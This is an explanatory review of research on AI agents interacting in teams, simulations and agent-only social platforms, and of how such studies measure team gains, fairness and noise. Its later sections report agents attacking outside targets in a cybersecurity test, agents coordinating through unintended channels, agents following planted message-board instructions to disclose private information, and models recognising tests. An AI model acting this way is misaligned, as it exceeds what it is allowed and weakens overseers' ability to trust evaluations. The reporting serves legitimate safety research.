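# What AI agents do when they interact: the measured evidence

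## What is an AI agent, and where have agents been watched interacting?

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue any text it receives) run in a loop with tools and a goal, so that it takes actions and reacts to their results. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after it answers, an agent can read a file, edit it, run a test, read the error message and edit again, until it reaches the goal or something stops it. The word "agent" is older than language models and has no agreed definition, but this one fits nearly all the systems that researchers have studied in groups since 2023.

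Companies now use agents to write software and answer customers, and individuals run them as assistants on their own computers. As their use grows, more of what each agent reads comes from other agents, such as messages, price offers and changes to shared code. Researchers have begun to measure what happens when agents interact in these ways.

### One turn of the loop

The model only takes in text and produces text. The rest of the agent is the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and turns. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) documented an early harness in unusual detail in *Generative Agents*. They placed 25 agents in Smallville, a simulated town with a cafe, a college and a pharmacy. All the agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time.

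Take the agent Isabella, who works in the cafe. A turn starts when the harness assembles the context, meaning all the text a model has in front of it when it chooses its next action. Isabella's context holds a short self-description, the current location, whatever is happening within a set visual range, and some memories. The full record of past events would not fit, so the harness ranks every memory by a simple sum:

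score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the harness last retrieved the memory, so a memory not retrieved for a game day keeps about 89% of its recency score before rescaling. The model grades the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10 (cleaning a room got a 2, asking a crush on a date an 8). Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the present situation. The top-ranked memories go into the context until it is full.

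The model then writes the action as a line of text, in this case that Isabella is making espresso for a customer. The harness moves the figure on the map, prompts the model for the effect on the coffee machine, and changes the machine's status from "off" to "brewing coffee". At the next step, the result enters the memory of every agent close enough to see it, and the loop runs again.

Agents interact in that last step. An agent cannot see another's plans, only the text that its own harness passes on, so changing the harness can change social behaviour even when the model stays the same. Park and colleagues tested how much the harness contributed by interviewing their agents with parts of the memory switched off and having 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. The full version was rated 29.89. The version with no access to its memory stream was rated 21.21, slightly below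 the 22.95 for paid crowd workers who answered as the agents.

A harness can make an agent appear to break a promise. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a report from the AI developer Altera, gives the example of an agent with separate modules for chat and action. When another agent asks it for a pickaxe, the chat module answers "Sure thing!" but the action module picks "explore", and the second agent sets off to mine without the pickaxe it was promised. The fault is in how the modules are connected, though someone who saw only the chat log might well call it lying. The developers fixed it by adding a central module that makes one decision and passes it to both speech and action.

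What people mean by "autonomous" also varies widely, depending on how much the harness lets the model decide. At the low end, a program prompts the model to write a forum post every few hours, on a schedule set by its owner, and the model chooses only the words. Agents on Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all language models, have more choice. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) describes how the platform prompts each agent at each step to choose one action from a list that includes posting, replying, searching the web and following or unfollowing others. In some Project Sid experiments, the agents wrote themselves a new sub-goal every five to ten seconds, though always under a community goal that the researchers had written.

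An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is further still along the scale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked each agent in a group to create something impressive and let it choose the project. Over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. A human still gave the first instruction, and the similarity of the projects suggests that much of the agents' taste came from training.

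### Tools and peers, capability and propensity

An orchestrator is an agent that hands out work, and a subagent is one that receives it and reports back. The orchestrator uses a subagent much like any other tool, sending a request and getting a result, and the subagent's own aims play no part. Peers are agents with no authority over each other. A peer may have instructions from someone else, a memory of earlier dealings, or a reason to hold something back. Anthropic judges that current agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. An orchestrator's success with fifty subagents is therefore weak evidence that fifty agents with different owners would work well together.

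A second distinction concerns what a test result means. Capability is what an agent can do when it tries and is well set up to succeed. Propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose. Observed behaviour is simply what happened, and either one can lie behind it. Smallville offers a small example of each:

- With access to its memories, the agent Abigail could describe an acquaintance, Rajiv. Without them it denied knowing him. That is capability, and it depended on the harness.
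- Isabella was planning a Valentine's Day party and rarely turned down a suggestion for it, even a professional networking event. Park and colleagues suspect the training that makes chat models polite. That is propensity.
- Twelve agents received an invitation to the party and five came. That is observed behaviour.

The attendance figure alone doesn't show whether the other seven agents forgot or preferred to stay away. When Park and colleagues interviewed them, three cited other commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to come. The interviews help only a little, because a model asked for a reason afterwards will usually give one.

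Models from 2026 show the same gap. Every model that Anthropic tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but they did not tend to act on this unprompted. A test on the reliability of sources would not have revealed the problem.

### Four kinds of setting

The most practical evidence comes from teams of agents working on a shared task. Anthropic, for instance, gave groups of up to 80 agents a shared forum, a shared code repository and twelve hours to build a fantasy game. Researchers can count what such a team finishes and compare that with what one agent finishes alone. They can learn little about conflicts of interest from these teams, because all the agents have the same goal. A bad product also does not prove bad teamwork, since all of Anthropic's games were poor even though the models differed greatly in how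 well they combined their code.

Games with payoffs reduce a situation to a few moves with known rewards. In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents sell goods that they get at the same wholesale price, and each tries to maximise its own profit. Economic theory gives a benchmark for what competing sellers should charge. The experimenter can also remove one thing, such as a private chat channel, and rerun the game to isolate its effect. But these games are unlike real use, where nobody gives an agent a table of payoffs. Models have also very likely seen the classic games in textbooks during training, so they may be reproducing the textbook answer.

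Simulated worlds offer less of that control but can show longer chains of events. In Smallville, only Isabella knew about the party at first. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew, and the researchers traced each case to a particular conversation in the agent's memory. Researchers can also rerun a simulation with one condition changed. For *Infected Smallville* (2025), they put a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, into the same town to study how the threat of disease affects where agents go and whom they meet.

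*Project Sid*, which placed its agents in the video game Minecraft, shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of the method. In one experiment, 25 agents owed a 20% tax on their belongings while three others campaigned for or against taxation, and halfway through the agents voted on changes to the law. In a run where the anti-tax side got the rate cut to between 5% and 10%, payments fell from 20% to 9%. When the researchers kept the law fixed, payments did not change. That control and the four repeats per condition give the result some credibility.

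The report's evidence that a religion spread is much weaker. In a single run, twenty "priests" of Pastafarianism, a parody faith, tried to convert a population of 500. The researchers counted an agent as at least an indirect convert once it had said "pasta" or "spaghetti", and their definition didn't allow for lapsing, so the count could never fall.

Ahn and colleagues acknowledge another limit of simulated worlds. The models learned from human writing, so agents that hold a vote don't show how voting could arise from nothing. Simulating two days in Smallville also took several real days and thousands of dollars in model fees, which discourages repeat runs.

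On live platforms, agents post for months and outsiders collect the record without running an experiment. Chirper.ai opened in April 2023 and, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), had passed 45,000 accounts within a few months. A human writes a short description of a character, and the platform then runs the character (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, 2026). Such records are larger and cover longer periods than those from any laboratory study, but causes are harder to identify from them.

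Hashemi and Macy found that when one agent followed another, the similarity between them rose about sixfold over a year on the study's measure, even for agents created without any description. They call this consistent with social influence. But the platform ran on a pool of different models, and a change of model could push many agents in the same direction at once. Fadaei and colleagues controlled for such shared changes with a separate term for each week, and still found that agents' language moved towards that of the agents they followed in how masculine or feminine it was. Agents probably do influence their followers, at least on that platform with those models.

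Two research teams report very different numbers of posts on the live platform Chirper.ai. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network*, report over 65,000 agents and 7.7 million posts. Fadaei and colleagues report about 70,000 agents and more than 140 million posts, which they filtered down to some 20,000 agents and 1.5 million original posts. The small difference in agents cannot explain eighteen times as many posts, so the teams presumably collected or counted posts differently.

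The largest platform so far is Moltbook, a forum for agents that opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports that it had about 2.6 million registered agents in February, some of which may not have been active.

| Setting | Agents | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents, 2023 (history) | 25 | Two game days | Park and colleagues |
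| Project Sid, 2024 (history) | About 1,000 at most; 500 in the run analysed | 2.5 hours for the run analysed | *Project Sid* |
| Chirper.ai, records from 2023–24 (history) | About 65,000 | One year of records | Zhu and colleagues for agents, Fadaei and colleagues for duration |
| Moltbook, 2026 | About 2.6 million registered | About three weeks old at the count | Li and colleagues |

Project Sid is usually cited as having 1,000 agents, but runs of that size overloaded the game server and left agents unresponsive at times, so the developers analysed the smaller run. The agents in the first three rows ran on models from 2023 and 2024, several generations behind those of late 2026, so these rows are better evidence of how the field began than of what agents do now.

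The number of agents grew about a hundred-thousandfold in three years, but researchers could see less of each one, which the table doesn't show. Park and colleagues could read any agent's memory, while researchers studying Moltbook work mainly from public posts.

### Why tests of single agents do not settle the matter

Most published scores for AI models come from one model working alone, but models that do well alone don't always do well in a group. Anthropic tested this with decisions such as whom to hire. It split the facts among four agents so that the facts all four had pointed to the wrong option. One agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. For most models, groups of four that held the same facts between them reached a correct majority in only 17% to 36% of episodes. Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest performer, did so in about 85%. Each figure is based on 400 episodes.

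Part of the reason is that in a group, an agent's context fills up with the output of other agents, including their mistakes. *Project Sid* describes an agent that wrongly says it is eating a bagel. The answer enters its memory, and the agent stops looking for food. In conversation, an error like this can spread to agents that would not have made it alone.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice. Anthropic expects more variety outside experiments, where agents have different histories and come from different developers, but still much less than among people. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and each had to name a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code. Eighteen chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Because the name is sensible, testing the agents individually would not have revealed a problem with any of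 the eighteen.

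## How do researchers measure what interacting agents do?

Suppose a team of five agents writes a program that passes 60% of its tests. The score measures how good the program is, but researchers can learn little about the teamwork from it, because one agent might have passed 70% alone. To study the interaction, they have to change how the agents are arranged, run the task again and check that the difference isn't due to chance. To measure behaviour such as lying or helping, they also have to count how often it occurs in long transcripts.

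### Choosing a comparison

The simplest comparison is between a team's score and a solo baseline, the score of one agent that gets the whole workload. If the team does better, the cause may be the division of work, the messages between agents, or the extra money spent. Five agents usually use more tokens than one, and developers charge for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Other comparisons help to separate these explanations.

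| Compare a team that can exchange messages with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
| Solo baseline: one agent with the whole workload | The net effect of dividing the work |
| Coordinator: one agent that serves all the users | The effect of giving each user a separate agent |
| Silent team: the same agents in the same environment, without a message channel | The effect of messages |
| Independent agents in parallel, each with its own part or copy of the work | The effect of any contact at all, beyond the extra labour |
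| Any of these with the same total number of tokens | The effect of organisation, beyond the extra spending |

Unlike independent agents, agents in a silent team still share a calendar or a codebase, so they can block each other or notice what the others have changed.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared several of these arrangements for agents that serve different users. In one environment, the agents of several researchers shared a limited overnight budget of tokens. A silent team of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the best possible outcome, a team with messages 30%, and a coordinator 64%. Messages therefore raised the result by 23 percentage points, but using separate agents instead of a coordinator still lowered it by 34. Either comparison alone would have missed one of these effects.

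Comparing separate agents with a coordinator shows how much the separate agents leave undone, though a coordinator isn't always a realistic alternative. Rival companies, for example, would hardly give their instructions to the same agent. In two environments, Paliskara and colleagues also ran one agent for one user, with nobody competing for the resource, to check that the model could do the task.

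Equal token use is hard to arrange when comparing one agent with a team. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the developer's tests of the new model, compares one agent with a team of five on ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Each agent had a limit of one million tokens, so the team could use five times as many. The team reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time, which Anthropic attributes to the agents working in parallel and using more tokens. To keep a busy server from distorting the result, Anthropic calculated each agent's time from its tokens and tool use, then counted the slowest agent's time as the team's.

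The advantage can disappear when researchers hold tokens equal. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites an Anthropic experiment in which a coordinated swarm found about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working separately with the same number of tokens. Which budget is fair depends on the question. Someone who needs a quick answer may be willing to use more tokens, but a researcher who wants to know whether agents benefit from talking has to control for token use.

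### Measuring the gap and who bears it

The coordination gap is the difference between the solo baseline's score and the team's score on the same work. With invented scores of 50% for the solo baseline and 25% for the team:

gap in points = 50 − 25 = 25 points

gap as a share = (50 − 25) / 50 = 50%

It helps to know both the gap in points and the share of the solo score that the team lost. If one agent scored 90% alone and the team scored 65%, the gap would be 25 points, but the team would have lost only 28% of the solo score. If the scores were 4% and 2%, the team would have lost half, but a two-point gap could easily be luck. A negative gap means the team did better.

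A group's total can also hide the fact that one user got nearly everything. The Jain index measures how evenly a group shares its outcomes. For n users with outcomes x:

Jain index = (sum of x)² / (n × sum of x²)

If four users have outcomes of 60, 40, 20 and 0, the sum is 120, and its square is 14,400. The squares of the four outcomes add up to 5,600, and four times that is 22,400. The index is 14,400 / 22,400, or about 0.64. It equals 1 when everyone gets the same, and 1/n when one of n users gets everything, which is 0.25 for four users.

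The index does not measure how large the outcomes are. Four users with 6, 4, 2 and 0 also score 0.64, and four users who each get the same tiny amount score a perfect 1, so the index means little without the total. When everyone gets zero, the formula divides zero by zero, so Paliskara and colleagues left those episodes out. This was unavoidable, but it removes the worst failures from the fairness figures. They also calculated the index for the best possible plan, which is a useful reference because the plan that gets the most done may favour some users.

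### How much of a gain is luck?

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured how much the results of two setups can differ when there is no good reason for a difference.

The researchers had originally asked whether agents do better when warned about earlier failures. In one setup, the agent got a summary of the failures at the start. In another, the harness added a warning whenever the agent repeated an action recorded from a failed attempt. A third setup had no warnings. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, worked through 100 customer-service tasks from the retail part of τ²-bench, which scores an agent by checking the shop's database afterwards. Each task ran twice in each setup. There were no earlier failures to warn about during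 the first run, so the three setups were practically the same.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared the first runs task by task. The setup without warnings succeeded on 21 tasks where the harness-warning setup failed, and the reverse happened on 11, a 10-point gap even though both setups were doing the same thing. When they repeated the experiment, each setup succeeded on 13 tasks where the other failed, so the gap was zero.

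The largest gap in the first round was 18 points, between the two kinds of warning. It was statistically significant even after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the researchers at first suspected a small real effect. They withdrew the idea when the gap was −3 points in the second round. Across all three pairs and both rounds, the gaps ranged from −3 to +18 points. The 18-point gap deserves some caution because the summary code still ran on every turn in that setup, although it changed nothing. The cleanest pair, without that complication, averaged 5 points over the two rounds (95% confidence interval −2 to +12).

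Chance alone would produce much of this spread. Suppose two setups get different results on 30 of 100 tasks, and each setup is equally likely to do better on any of those 30. The gap between their overall scores will then stay within about 11 points in 95% of experiments. A gain smaller than that, from one run of 100 tasks, is weak evidence that one setup is better.

Adding tasks makes small gains easier to detect, but the improvement is slow. For a setup that succeeds half the time, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that a researcher needs about 250 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points, and about 1,000 for a gain of 5 points. The public retail test has 114 tasks. The calculation assumes that both setups run on the same tasks. With separate sets, each setup needs 388 tasks for the 10-point gain and 1,565 for the 5-point gain.

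The researchers then listed ten published gains from multi-agent and related methods. Seven were below 12 points and one was between 12 and 15. The gain for AgentVerse, an early framework for groups of agents, was 1.8 points on a programming test. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't refute any of these results, because the original studies used other models, tasks and sample sizes. In their own checks, the noise was about zero on airline tasks and reached 20 points with the larger model Claude Sonnet 4.5, although each check used only 30 tasks. Still, a gain of a few points should count as unproven until someone has run the baseline more than once and shown how much its score varies between runs.

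Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also recommend counting only the cases in which a coordination method could act. In their study, these were second attempts at failed tasks. Neither kind of warning showed a benefit in these attempts, but the two setups differed on only 8 to 17 tasks in each comparison, too few to rule out a benefit.

### What would chance look like?

Since researchers can't rerun the history of a live platform, they can instead build a null model, which is shuffled or random data that shows what value a measure would have if there were no real effect.

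Suppose 30% of the replies on a forum for agents get a reply back. To find out whether agents are answering each other, a researcher can shuffle who replied to whom, while keeping the number of replies each agent sent and received. If 28% of replies still get a reply back after the shuffle, most of the apparent conversation comes from a few busy agents replying to each other by chance. If only 5% do, agents return replies much more often than their activity alone would explain.

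A permutation test shuffles the data many times and counts how often the shuffled data look at least as striking as the real data. With a small data set, researchers can check every possible arrangement instead. Suppose four teams with a message channel score 70, 75, 80 and 85, and four without one score 50, 55, 60 and 65. There are 70 ways to split these eight scores into two groups of four, and only one puts the four highest scores in the messaging group. If the channel made no difference, a result this good would occur once in 70 times, or about 1.4% of the time.

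Researchers can test for coordination by comparing agents' activity with a shuffled version of it, but it is difficult to decide what the shuffle should preserve. If a program activates every agent at fixed hours, their posts will cluster in time without any contact between them, and a shuffle that ignores the schedule will make this look like coordination. Some researchers studying Moltbook therefore examine the intervals between posts. Copies of one model may also make the same choices without communicating. The 18 identical branch names in Anthropic's game-building experiment look like a secret agreement when compared with random names, but the fair comparison is with the names that the same model picks when it works alone.

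### Turning transcripts into counts

A score can't show whether an agent lied to a peer or cancelled its work without asking. For that, researchers define categories and label the transcript, message by message or action by action. To test whether the categories are clear, two people label the same material separately, and Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

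Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give. Suppose two raters check 100 messages for false claims. They both mark 10 messages as false and 80 as fine, and they disagree on the other 10, five in each direction, so they agree on 90%. Each rater marked 15 messages as false, and two people who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5% of the messages. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. The raw percentage is more misleading for rarer behaviours, because raters would agree more often by chance.

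Agents now produce more text than people can read, so researchers often use language models to label it. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software for this work. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, warns that this method gives researchers a lot of freedom. They choose which model does the labelling, how the categories are worded, how much text to label at once and which statistics to run on the labels. Each choice may be defensible, but someone who tries enough combinations can find one that gives the result they hoped for.

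These choices can affect results more than the effect under study. According to Anthropic's card for Opus 5, changing the judge model on DRACO, a benchmark for research reports, can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking. Comparisons under one judge can therefore be reliable even where the absolute scores are not. A judge may also favour its own model. In *Worse Together*, Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether agents had permission to stop other users' jobs, and it was also one of the models compared.

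Running the judge several times reveals some of the uncertainty in its labels. Pilditch and colleagues analysed a machine-learning research project by a Claude Opus 4.7 agent that launched 79 subagents. They also used Opus 4.7 as the judge, which labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times by type of research activity. All five labels matched for 81.7% of the outputs. This shows that the judge is fairly stable, but the labels could still be wrong, since a model that misapplies a category may do so all five times. Judges from different developers are less likely to share a mistake, but Pilditch and colleagues say that establishing whether labels are valid usually requires comparing them with labels from human experts.

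In the project, only two of the 580 outputs got the label "hypothesising". The agent may have rarely formed hypotheses, or it may have formed them while doing something else, in which case the rule of one label per output would have hidden them.

The same paper shows that interaction is much harder to label. The software found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written, and the researchers tried to determine why. The purpose stayed unclear in 558 cases. The judge labelled 214, unanimously in 77.6% of them, and simple rules settled the rest. The agreement figure covers less than a quarter of the 922 cases, so readers also need to know how many got no label.

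### Why laboratory results may not carry over

A test's instructions can produce the behaviour the test is meant to detect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a single-agent example from the UK AISI, which gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. In a group experiment, telling sellers to maximise profit at any cost, or hinting that a secret channel exists, can shift the results just as much. Researchers can check for this effect by repeating the experiment with more neutral wording.

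Many experiments also use copies of one model for the whole team. This setup, called self-play, can make coordination look easier than it would be among unfamiliar agents, because the copies share habits. Cross-play, which pairs agents that were not matched in advance, is a harder test. Fifty copies also don't provide fifty independent observations. Anderson argues that when one copy goes wrong in a situation, others in that situation are likely to do so too.

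Another problem is that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. When OpenAI simulated ordinary coding work for its own staff, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it recognised the test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios, with 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this and its limited testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

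Recognising a test distorts the results most if it changes a model's behaviour, which is harder to measure. OpenAI checked for this by excluding every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion of being tested. On the remaining tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but a model could still recognise a test without writing it down.

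Anthropic has tried to get around this by looking at the model's internal activity. Its tools linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's, which come from written reasoning. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, and it applies at least as much to group experiments, where payoff tables and contrived conflicts between requests may show agents that they are being tested.

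### What developers publish before release

In August 2026, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, wrote that system cards contained almost no tests of agents in groups. The exceptions were Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses, and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reported results for a multi-agent version of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The team scored 86.57%, and the best single agent scored 83.73%. On the same test, a team of ten Opus 5 agents scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent. The team finished almost six times as fast as one agent with a limit of ten million tokens, but it cost more. Anthropic used a pre-release version of Opus 5 without its safety filters, and advises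 readers to rely on the comparison more than on the absolute scores.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again has a multi-agent section, but the only benchmark in it is ProgramBench, which measures capability, as the earlier tests did.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra measures propensity, using tests OpenAI wrote after its agents coordinated through channels nobody intended them to use during an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On problems much like those in the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about the presence of other agents, and about contacting them, in 43% of sampled runs. Astra did so in under 4%, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%.

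In a second test, an agent without internet access could reach a message board that contained instructions, such as to disclose private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are better for comparing the two models than for predicting what either does in normal use.

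OpenAI acknowledges that these measurements leave out contact between agents working for the same user in the same harness of Codex, its coding product, although OpenAI had noticed such contact in internal testing. The multi-agent sections of the Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Astra cards also have no test in which agents act for different users and must share something both want.

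## When do several agents achieve more than one?

Extra computers speed up a job only as far as the job divides into parts that can run at the same time. Amdahl's law, a classical formula from computing, gives the limit for n computers when a share p of the work is divisible:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

Under Amdahl's law, ten computers finish a job about 5.3 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can be divided among them, but only about 1.2 times as fast if 20% can. *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of language models also follow the classical laws of distributed computing, and that the gain depends on the structure of the task. But Amdahl's law covers only speed and assumes communication takes no time. Agents use part of their budget on messages and can pass on mistakes, so a team may also do worse work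 than one agent.

### Five ways to organise the work

The most systematic comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The version from April 2026 covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and an architecture, meaning the way the agents are organised. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and none was newer than 2025. There were five architectures:

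- **Single agent:** one agent does all the work, with the whole history in its context.
- **Independent:** several agents work without any contact, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the task among subagents and checks what they return, over several rounds.
- **Decentralised:** peers debate in rounds, with every agent able to message every other, until they reach a consensus.
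- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the work, but the subagents can also exchange some messages directly.

All five had the same prompts and tools. Kim and colleagues also matched the average number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per trial, so the agents in a team had to share the number of tokens that a single agent could use alone. The match was imperfect, because they also report that the teams' token budgets were 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's.

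### Divisible and sequential tasks

The effect of using a team varied widely between tasks. The changes below are relative to the single-agent baseline, averaged over models.

| Benchmark | Solo baseline | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
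| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The average change across all benchmarks and team types was −0.3%, but almost no individual result was close to that average. The finance score rose by 28 percentage points under an orchestrator, and the PlanCraft score fell by 40 percentage points with independent agents.

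The transcripts suggest why. A single agent researching a merger searched the news, then company filings, then followed up leads one at a time, and ran out of turns before it had covered much. In the centralised team, three agents worked without waiting for one another, one on regulatory news, one on the filings and one on the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns: it looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. The team's messages also used up the token budget. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average and hybrid teams took 44.3. With a budget of 4,800 tokens, that allows about 670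 tokens per turn for a single agent and 110 for a hybrid team, which is very little for a task where each step depends on keeping track of the previous ones.

### Do teams stop helping above 45%?

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression, a formula that predicts each configuration's score from properties of the model, task and team. Two of its terms describe what happens as the number of agents grows:

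effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × solo baseline

The units are standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17 standard deviations above the average baseline, an accuracy of roughly 45%. Above that level, the formula predicts that extra agents lower the score. The proposed reason is that an agent that already solves most tasks leaves few failures for a team to fix, but the team still has the overhead of coordination.

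The 45% figure is uncertain. The 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could lie well to either side. The 0.236 is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for results from the same benchmark being related, which leaves only six separate groups. The solo baseline term on its own remains significant, and Kim and colleagues treat this as support for the 45% finding. But that term mostly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team, not that the team's advantage disappears.

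They also checked the rule on 16 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and it correctly predicted whether a team would help or hurt in 15. But each pair used only 20 tasks, so each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. Half of the pairs came from SWE-bench Verified, and when Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MAC-Bench*, sorted 50 tasks from that benchmark by structure, they classed 98% as single or mostly serial work. Teams may have lost there because there was little work to divide, regardless of how well a single agent scored.

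Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. They compared a single agent with a team made up of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. Over about 7,950 conversations, with equal limits on output tokens, the team scored 28 points lower on average (95% confidence interval −44 to −12). It scored lower in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the technical checks and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

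That is a strong result against this particular team, but the team had a design fault. The orchestrator gave instructions about tools whose descriptions it could not see. When told to change data, the database agent did exactly what the instruction said only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi had planned a repaired version but did not run it on the full set. Their experiment also could not determine whether teams help less as models improve. A low score for a single agent is therefore a reason to try a team, but the team may not do better.

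### How checking limits errors

In their best-known result, Kim and colleagues found that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralised teams by 4.4. A plausible explanation is that when a final step combines the outputs of independent agents without checking them, any agent's mistake goes straight into the result, whereas an orchestrator can compare the outputs and reject one that contradicts the others.

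The 17.2 figure estimates, from tokens in the transcripts, the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how many times more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks on average and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed 53.7%, practically the same as single agents. In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect after accounting for the other measures. Central checking seems to repair much of the damage from splitting up the work, without making the team better than one agent on average.

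The regression as a whole also explains only part of the variation in scores, about 37% on configurations that Kim and colleagues held back (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The regression was better at ranking architectures, and correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the held-back configurations. However, these came from benchmarks used to fit it, and scores on an entirely new benchmark were difficult to predict.

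### Do newer models change the picture?

Chen and colleagues built MAC-Bench for teams of agents because most benchmarks were not designed for them. It has 48 tasks in business operations and software engineering, each with 3 to 10 substantial branches of work that depend on one another. The researchers ran a single agent and four published team systems on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and on DeepSeek-Flash, with extended reasoning switched off. Every system had the same limit on total tokens for a given task.

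Only one team, Meta-Team, beat the single agent. With GPT-6 Luna, it achieved 22.6% of the goals, compared with 17.7% for the single agent. With DeepSeek-Flash, it achieved 23.9%, compared with 21.9%. The other three teams stayed below 10%. Meta-Team had adapted its organisation on separate practice tasks before the test, so its lead may reflect preparation as well as teamwork. No system fully completed more than three of the 48 tasks. Each task was run only once, so a difference of one completed task means little.

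Subject area is a poor guide to whether to use a team. In the study by Kim and colleagues, teams gained most on financial analysis. But on the financial tasks in MAC-Bench, the single agent beat Meta-Team by 21.1% to 12.1% with GPT-6 Luna and by 30.7% to 8.3% with DeepSeek-Flash. Finance includes both separate lines of research, which are easy to divide among agents, and accounts that have to agree with each other, which are hard to divide. Meta-Team did best on project management, where it scored 42.7% with GPT-6 Luna, compared with 26.1% for the single agent.

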